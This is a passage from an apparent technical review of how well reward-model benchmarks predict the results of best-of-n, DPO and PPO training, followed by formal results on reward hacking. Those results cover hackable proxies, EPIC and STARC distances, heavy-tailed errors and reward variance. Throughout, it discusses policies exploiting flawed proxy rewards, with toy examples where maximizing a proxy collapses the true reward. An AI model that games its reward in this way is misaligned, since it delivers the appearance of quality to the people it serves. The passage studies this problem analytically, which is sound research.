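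The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy correlated most strongly with best-of-n results when the chosen responses came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared top responses with middling ones. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, to where most responses are good and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from better ones. A benchmark full of obviously bad rejected answers doesn't test that distinction.

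Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 with most of the measures tested. When the number of human comparisons was held fixed, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Testing reward models on the same subject as the task helped predict best-of-n results but not PPO results. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO.

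All ten reward models share a base model and differ mainly in how many labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers differ in data, size and biases, and accuracy may reflect these differences less consistently. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent experiments would.

### What people preferred after DPO

Frick and colleagues used real reward models and human voters. To keep the cost down, they trained their policies with DPO, a method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023 for learning directly from comparisons.

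DPO starts from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty with price $\beta$. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the last term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$, written entirely in terms of the policy. DPO adjusts the policy to minimize

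$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The expression in brackets is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.14, and the formula gives the chosen response a 53% chance of being preferred. The loss is still high, so training keeps raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

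This experiment used reward models only to pick the preference pairs. The team collected 8,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each. They then selected nine reward models from popular and high-scoring ones on RewardBench, and each model scored all 128,000 responses. The top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models, became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had picked their training pairs. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies' answers.

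| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *No training (the starting policy)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

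The Arena score is a rating like those used in chess, and the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Four of the nine reward models, all well regarded at the time, produced policies that voters liked no better than the untrained one. The size of the reward model did not predict the quality of the policy either. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, ranked last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM reward model clearly beat the 20-billion-parameter version. The larger InternLM model had the higher average accuracy on PPE's correctness tests (63% against 60%).

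Of all the measures in PPE, plain accuracy on the human-preference pairs predicted these scores best. The pairs contain answers from 20 language models, so a reward model's scores also imply a ranking of those models, and PPE measures how well this ranking correlates with the voters' ranking. That correlation had almost no relation to the quality of the trained policy. Frick and colleagues' explanation is that a ranking of 20 models averages over thousands of responses, so errors on individual answers can cancel out, whereas DPO learns from individual answers, where the errors remain.

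Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the single domain that best predicted Arena scores. The correlation between the published accuracies and Arena scores is about 0.75 for mathematics, 0.41 for programming and 0.16 for instruction following. This contrasts with the weak result for mathematics pairs under PPO in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although they measured gold reward on mathematics prompts rather than general appeal to voters.

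A reward model's scores in its weak categories also predicted the trained model's quality slightly better than its average score did. The team put the scores for each category of prompt (such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics) on a common scale and summarized each reward model by a low, middle or high point among its categories. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 near the low end, compared with 0.77 overall. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but a difference of 0.03 across nine reward models is hardly any evidence for it.

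These comparisons rest on only nine cases and, by the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. A single case can also change the result substantially. Average accuracy on the five correctness tests has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The predictor and the outcome are also closely related, since Chatbot Arena's visitors supplied both the preference pairs and the final votes. When the team adjusted the votes for style, such as length and formatting, the correlations for the human-preference pairs fell slightly, while those for the correctness tests did not change.

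DPO is also an undemanding test of a reward model, because the reward models scored responses from the starting policy once, before training, and never scored the policy's responses as it changed. PPE's measures of decline under best-of-n selection predicted little here, but they might matter more in PPO, where training can push the policy toward bad responses that the reward model scores highly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

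### Good for selection, poor for reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both kinds of optimization. For best-of-n, a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. (Tulu 3 is a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the SFT version has completed only the first stage of training, on example answers.) Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected, which is the best-supported figure in this literature.

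The choice of policy makes the benchmark look slightly more predictive. The team had also tried stronger policies, but most of the 16 answers these produced were already correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. A designer with a strong policy can expect benchmark scores to predict its quality less well.

The team used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A policy that Tulu's developers had trained with DPO on much the same preference data scored 60.3.

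| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine strong reward models built on Tulu, benchmark scores were almost useless for predicting PPO results. The benchmark scores span nearly 19 points, but the PPO results span only 1.2. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5, produced the best PPO result, 60.7, while the one with the highest benchmark score produced a PPO result of 59.8. The correlation within this group is about −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only nine cases.

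Across 17 reward models, the published benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the quality of the policy after PPO, but most of that comes from one reward model that scored 6.1 and ruined its policy. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.2, while the correlation for best-of-16 falls only from 0.91 to 0.87. A designer can use the benchmark to rule out a terrible reward model before PPO, but not to pick the best of several decent ones.

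The flat results may be partly due to the team reporting the best checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of training settings. Under this method, a reward model whose policy improves and then collapses can score as well as one whose policy improves and stays good. This is a sensible way to measure how much a reward model can improve a policy, but it hides the later decline that a designer worried about overoptimization wants to predict.

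The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the most surprising results. They had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers in best-of-16, yet PPO with them gained at most 2.3 points over the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models and the policy having different lineages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta and Tulu's developers trained it further in different ways. They did not test models from wholly different families, because PPO is hard to run when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently. PPO gains also shrank, though less, when the reward model was built on Tulu but trained only on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO.

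The gap remained when the team reran PPO with a weaker KL penalty, and they did not establish its cause. One possibility is that a reward model from another branch gives unreliable scores to the kinds of text this policy drifts towards during PPO. Best-of-16 sampling would not reveal this problem because it leaves the policy unchanged. The team advises applying the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

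The penalty for using a reward model that doesn't share the policy's lineage may depend on the setup. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 3 policy on mathematics with nine reward models, and the two best results came from reward models built on InternLM, a different family, followed by those built on Llama. The differences were small, and mathematics may be a special case because correct answers look much the same whichever model writes them.

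### Sixteen benchmark designs

Kim and colleagues asked which features of a benchmark make it predictive. They worked mainly with mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct, so that disagreement about human preferences could not affect the results. Nine of their 14 reward models were ordinary ones and five were process reward models. The policies that generated the answers were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specializes in mathematics.

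Instead of comparing benchmarks only with the final policies, they defined a "degree of overoptimization", $\gamma$ (gamma). They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, applied best-of-n selection, and plotted reward against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence. To these points they fitted curves of the form $x(\alpha - \beta x)$, which Gao and colleagues had found to describe best-of-n. With $f$ as the fitted curve for the gold reward and $g$ as the one for the proxy,

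$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the end of the measured range. The numerator is the area between the curves, and the denominator is the area under the gold curve. A proxy that matches the gold reward has a $\gamma$ of 0.

Take a gold curve $f(x) = x(1 - 0.3x)$ and a proxy curve $g(x) = x(1 - 0.1x)$, over the range from 0 to 2. The gap between them is $0.2x^2$, so

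$$\int_0^2 0.2x^2\,dx = \frac{0.2 \times 8}{3} \approx 0.533, \qquad \int_0^2 (x - 0.3x^2)\,dx = 2 - 0.8 = 1.2$$

and $\gamma$ is $0.533 / 1.2$, or 0.44. The gold curve peaks at $x = 1.67$ and then dips slightly, while the proxy curve keeps rising. More than half of the area between them lies to the left of that peak, where both rewards are still going up. Despite its name, then, $\gamma$ measures the whole gap between proxy and gold reward, and it can be large even if the gold reward never falls.

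The published values confirm this reading. With correctness as the gold reward, the Mistral policy's best reward model had a $\gamma$ of 0.42, and best-of-64 selection with it got 56.2% of the problems right. The corresponding figures were 0.74 and 39.6% for a middling reward model, and 0.99 and 26.2% for the worst. These three points lie almost exactly on a straight line, and most of the others are close to it. In effect, $\gamma$ measures how much of the possible improvement a reward model fails to deliver in best-of-n. It is therefore almost guaranteed to correlate strongly with best-of-64 results on the same problems, so its correlation with PPO results (r² above 0.7) is more informative.

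Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took 512,000 inferences (1,024 answers to each of 500 problems) and requires the gold reward. A benchmark that approximates $\gamma$ would take far less compute, so Kim and colleagues built 16 designs from the same problems, varying the source of the right and wrong answers, the number of each, and how successes were counted. Some of the designs are below, with r² values that show how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each accounts for when correctness is the gold reward.

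| Right answers | Wrong answers | Counting rule | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, human | One, GPT-4 without preference training | Pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, GPT-4 without preference training | Pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from varied models | Pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three styles by GPT-4o | Three styles by GPT-4o | Average over pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
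| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from varied models | Must beat all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Right ones must beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, where scores gave practically no information about the trained model's quality. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while the wrong answers were much longer, so a reward model could do well without checking any mathematics. One small reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, scored 95.1% on these pairs, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step. Among the reward models used with the Mistral model, it produced the worst best-of-64 selection and the worst PPO policy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B,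 which led to the best PPO policy, scored just 66.4% on the original pairs.

The largest improvement came from drawing the wrong answers from many models. With a mixture, r² for the Mistral policy was 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 when a single model supplied them, depending on which one. Rewriting the same answers in three styles, as RM-Bench does, added little. Using more wrong answers per problem helped further, as Wen and colleagues also found, though the effect was larger here.

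### Why the closest match to gamma was not the best guide to PPO

The bottom two rows of the table use the same answers and differ only in the counting rule. The strict rule, under which every right answer must outscore every wrong one, tracked $\gamma$ better for the Mistral policy (0.94 against 0.89). The other rule, which averages over pairs, tracked PPO better (0.83 against 0.74).

The difference between the two optimizers may explain this. A single overrated answer can spoil a best-of-n selection. A strict rule penalizes such answers, so it fits $\gamma$ well, because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n experiments. PPO learns from many sampled answers, good and bad, so one misranked answer does less harm if better answers mostly get higher scores. Kim and colleagues say PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a perfect ranking. They also see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, because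 a benchmark refined to match $\gamma$ reflects whatever is peculiar to best-of-n. They recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark without making it the target.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison rests on ten PPO runs, which give 0.83 against 0.74. Leaving out one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, narrows the gap to 0.86 against 0.82. For the Llama policy, with nine runs, the published scores give 0.82 against 0.78. The difference is in the same direction for both policies, but they shared most of their reward models.

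PPO results also differed little between reward models. For the Mistral policy, best-of-64 results ranged from 26% to 56%, while PPO results ranged from 26.0% to 30.2%. With 500 problems, a score near 28% has a standard error of about two percentage points. A benchmark that explains 83% of the variation among such results is probably also fitting some of the noise.

### Predictors chosen after the results

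The studies with the strongest correlations also tested the most candidate measures. Frick and colleagues compared 49 combinations of measure and category on their human-preference pairs, and another 25 on the correctness tests, with the same nine Arena scores. With nine cases, an unrelated measure has about a 1 in 40 chance of a correlation above 0.67, so 74 unrelated and independent measures would produce about two such correlations by luck. This figure is only a rough guide because these measures overlap heavily, and selection is less of a concern for accuracy, which was a natural candidate from the start. But the more specific findings, such as the lead of mathematics and the value of weak areas, might not be reproduced with a second set of reward models.

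The same concern applies to the sixteen designs. Kim and colleagues knew every reward model's $\gamma$ when they compared the designs, so the r² of 0.94 is the best of 16 fits to the same 14 reward models. Drawing different random answers for the benchmark left the results almost unchanged, which rules out luck in the choice of answers, but this check used the same reward models and problems.

They then tested the design with three right and three wrong answers, averaged over pairs, in new domains, which comes closest to a forecast. With nine reward models and best-of-16 selection, the new benchmark predicted results on programming problems better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, where the policy had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, the r² was not significant, but the rankings still agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation above 0.6. RM-Bench had a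 strong negative correlation on safety, meaning that reward models with higher scores tended to select worse responses. GPT-4o-mini judged the safety outcomes on a sample of 200 prompts, which adds noise. The extension covered only best-of-n, the easier case, so the evidence for the advice about PPO designs still comes only from mathematics problems.

The test of RewardBench 2 was fairer in one respect, because Malik and colleagues neither tuned the benchmark to the reward models they trained nor chose it from several designs by how well it matched their PPO results. Its scores predicted best-of-n results very well but did not distinguish between the good reward models under PPO. The researchers saw the same pattern when they checked RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE on the same 17 reward models, so the weakness is not specific to RewardBench 2. The outcome of a PPO run depends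 partly on how well the reward model, policy and training prompts match, which a score computed from the reward model alone cannot reflect.

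## Mathematical results on judging an objective without optimizing it

Unlike a benchmark, which estimates a proxy's faults from examples, a theorem can cover every policy that training might reach, as long as its assumptions hold. The strictest requirement for a proxy is that raising it never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out which proxies meet this requirement.

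### Proxies that nobody can hack

Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies with

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward, because any set that scores strictly higher than another on the proxy has at least as high a true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

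The safe case is no longer safe once the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the two-room proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The general theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can shift slightly in every direction. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This follows because average reward is linear, a sum of rewards each weighted by how often the policy collects it. If two non-constant linear functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction.

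For responses to a single prompt, the proxy would therefore have to equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant. Ranking every response correctly isn't enough. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards 0, 1.5 and 2, so the proxy has 100% accuracy. A policy that always writes B earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5. A policy that writes C 60% of the time and A otherwise averages 1.2 on both. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, even though maximizing it fully would produce C, the best response.

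Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that an unhackable proxy which is neither trivial nor equivalent always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used without stating: the vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on a single line. A training run visits only finitely many checkpoints, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

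The theorem can't be used to forecast which proxies will cause trouble, because almost every proxy fails its test, including many that would never cause any. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such behaviour.

### Distances between rewards

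A graded measure would be more useful, but comparing two reward functions value by value is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the preferences between policies. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

In 2020 Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes two harmless differences before it compares anything. One is scale. The other is potential shaping, which adds a term

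$$\delta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\delta$ is the discount on future rewards and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The agent receives a payment on entering a state and gives it back on leaving, so over a whole run the payments cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. After removing both differences, EPIC calculates

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

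where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes a third difference, which depends on how the environment behaves. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 1 for both. To compare two reward functions, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) converts each to a standard form that is the same for all such variants, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves that distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

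This extra step allows a guarantee about regret, the true reward lost by following the proxy. If the proxy scores $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_{\text{true}} - \min_\pi J_{\text{true}}\right) \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the given environment. Suppose the best possible policy earns 10, the worst earns 0, and $U \cdot d$ is 0.05. Then no change of policy that the proxy favours can cost more than 0.5, however hard anyone optimizes. There is also a matching lower bound: a large distance means that some change favoured by the proxy really is costly. EPIC's guarantee uses the overall size of the true reward in place of the gap between the best and worst policies. Since that size can be far larger than the gap, a small EPIC distance may still allow the proxy to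 lose most of what is at stake.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. A STARC distance reached 0.856, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. In a continuous task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimates, on a scale from 0 to 2, ranked four alternative rewards correctly. But a reward whose actual distance from the true one was 0 was estimated at 0.90, so such an estimate can rank candidates but can't be used in the regret bound.

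A larger obstacle is that calculating a proxy's distance from the true reward requires the true reward. Without it, we can still measure the distance between two candidate proxies. If they are 0.6 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the true reward. Agreement between them proves much less, because two reward models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistakes.

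### Low test error, high regret

The usual substitute for the true reward is a labelled test set, but Skalse and colleagues point out that optimization moves the policy away from the outputs the test set covers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem and shows that a learned reward can have a low test error and still lead to high regret once a policy optimizes it.

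In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses, one good, one plain and one odd. The initial policy writes the good response half the time, the odd one once in a million times, and the plain one the rest of the time.

| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Plain | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | 0.0001% | −5 | 5 |

On the initial policy's own responses, the proxy has an average error of 0.00001 and a correlation of 0.9998 with the true reward. It misranks about one in 250,000 of the pairs that differ in quality. But the policy that maximizes the proxy always writes the odd response and earns a true reward of −5.

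A KL penalty delays the collapse. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy under a penalty with price $\beta$ multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Lowering $\beta$ gives these results:

| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Share of odd responses | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *no training* | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.008% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
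| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 3.9% | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 54% | 3.16 | −2.28 |
| 0.25 | 12.9 | 95% | 4.78 | −4.68 |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would expect further improvement. The odd response has no visible effect until its exponential advantage outweighs its rarity, and then it takes over within a small range of $\beta$.

A low enough test error would rule this out. If the average error under the initial policy is $\varepsilon$ and every response has a probability of at least $p$, then the regret from maximizing the proxy is at most $\varepsilon / p$. In the example, this bound is 10 and the actual regret is 6. The bound is useless for free text because $p$ is so small. A 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ even if each token has a probability of one half, and the average error would have to be smaller than that to guarantee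 low regret.

The distances depend on the same choice of weights. EPIC's formula gives a distance of 0.01 between these two rewards if each response's weight is its initial probability, and 0.985, nearly the maximum, if all three responses have equal weight. The second figure correctly reflects the danger, but calculating it requires knowing that the odd response exists and how bad it is.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) defined reward hacking around this situation in *Correlated Proxies*. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the initial one, but the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The invented proxy meets both conditions, and maximizing it lowers the true reward from 0.5 to −5. The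 three-response proxy with 100% accuracy, which is hackable under Skalse's definition, is not hackable under this one, because maximizing it leads to the best response. This definition is much closer to what a designer wants to know. A designer can estimate the correlation in advance by having people rate a sample of the initial policy's outputs, but the second condition concerns a policy that doesn't exist yet.

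### How heavy the tail is

Large errors on rare outputs do more or less damage depending on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0$$

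With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It only has to produce extreme scores slightly more often. If responses that score about $x$ have probability $q$ at the start and the new policy writes them with a larger probability $\alpha$, the cost in KL is roughly

$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

Suppose a starting policy has a $1/x^2$ chance of scoring above $x$, and a new policy must raise the average score by 10 points. Reaching a score of 1,000 one time in 100 achieves this and requires a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats from the starting policy. Reaching 100,000 one time in 10,000 gives the same gain with 0.0014 nats. If the chance is instead $e^{-x}$, a light tail, both methods require about 10 nats.

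Kwa and colleagues prove that if error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, there are policies with enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the initial policy whose true reward is no better than the initial policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though training may not find such policies. They also consider selecting only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence of error and true reward, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches the initial average as the threshold rises. Laidlaw and colleagues had already argued that a KL penalty on actions can fail, and proposed penalizing changes in the states a policy visits. The heavy-tail problem applies to that penalty too if it uses KL divergence.

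The opposite theorem is reassuring but needs more assumptions. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the doubtful assumption. In the invented example, every error is bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but the true reward still collapses because the one large error falls on the worst response.

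They examined two real reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran a search that alters tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model had a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$ of writing it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only 0.02 higher.

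So both reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only two fairly small models and concerns the proxy reward rather than the error itself. A sample of 16,000 would miss a response that appears once in a million.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about a designer's preferences a proxy objective must contain to be safe. They consider an extremely capable agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a proxy the designer fixed beforehand. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

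They call a result catastrophic if the true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between two baselines. The first is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of anyone's preferences. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies there achieves nothing but does little harm. The second is the true reward when the capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. They assume the second baseline is much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

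If the proxy keeps the average true reward above the threshold, the information it contains about the true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The number $b$ is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained there. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Its effect is large because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify a great many.

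For example, if $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the whole bound is about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, about 60 times as many as OpenAI's summarization team collected.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. Their conclusion depends mostly on that argument, which is open to question. If one group is as broad as "the power grid keeps running", a capable agent can reach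 it in nearly every environment. Its attainability is then close to 1, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4.

They also prove that weak optimization can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer conveys, some proxy with some limit on optimization pressure will beat the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the policies that look equally good without that information turn out better than others. This proves that a useful amount of pressure exists, but not how much that is. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a similar model to link the number of comparisons to a usable KL budget. Goldilocks' Law can't serve as a forecast for a particular reward model, because nobody knows the model's attainabilities or the two baselines.

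### Accurate but slow teachers

All these results concern where optimization could end up. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast it gets there. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the responses a policy gives to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

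Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas variance depends on the gaps between them. The gaps matter because reinforcement learning raises a response's probability according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per response, the push on response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Take a good and a bad response, each with a probability of 50%. If a reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the push on the good one is 0.005. If another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the push is 0.2, or 40 times as strong. Both models have perfect accuracy.

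Multiplying the first model's scores by 40 would close the gap here, and developers often put scores on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem when a reward model uses most of its range to separate responses that the policy almost never writes, because the scores of the likely responses are still close together relative to that range.

Razin and colleagues prove three results, all for training with exact gradients and very small steps.

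- **Low variance means slow learning.** The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, is at least proportional to the average initial reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.
- **Accuracy doesn't determine speed.** For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that teaches quickly. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else, so training soon concentrates on that response.
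- **The best reward model depends on the policy.** Suppose two reward models each single out a different good response. A policy that sometimes writes the first response learns quickly from the first model. From the second model it gets practically no signal, because it almost never writes the response that this model rewards.

The last two proofs cover only policies with a separate parameter for each response. These policies are far simpler than language models. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores affects which response is selected. This fits the finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. It might also help explain why Malik and colleagues' best-scoring reward models did poorly with a policy of a different lineage, though those experiments didn't measure reward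 variance.

### What the experiments found

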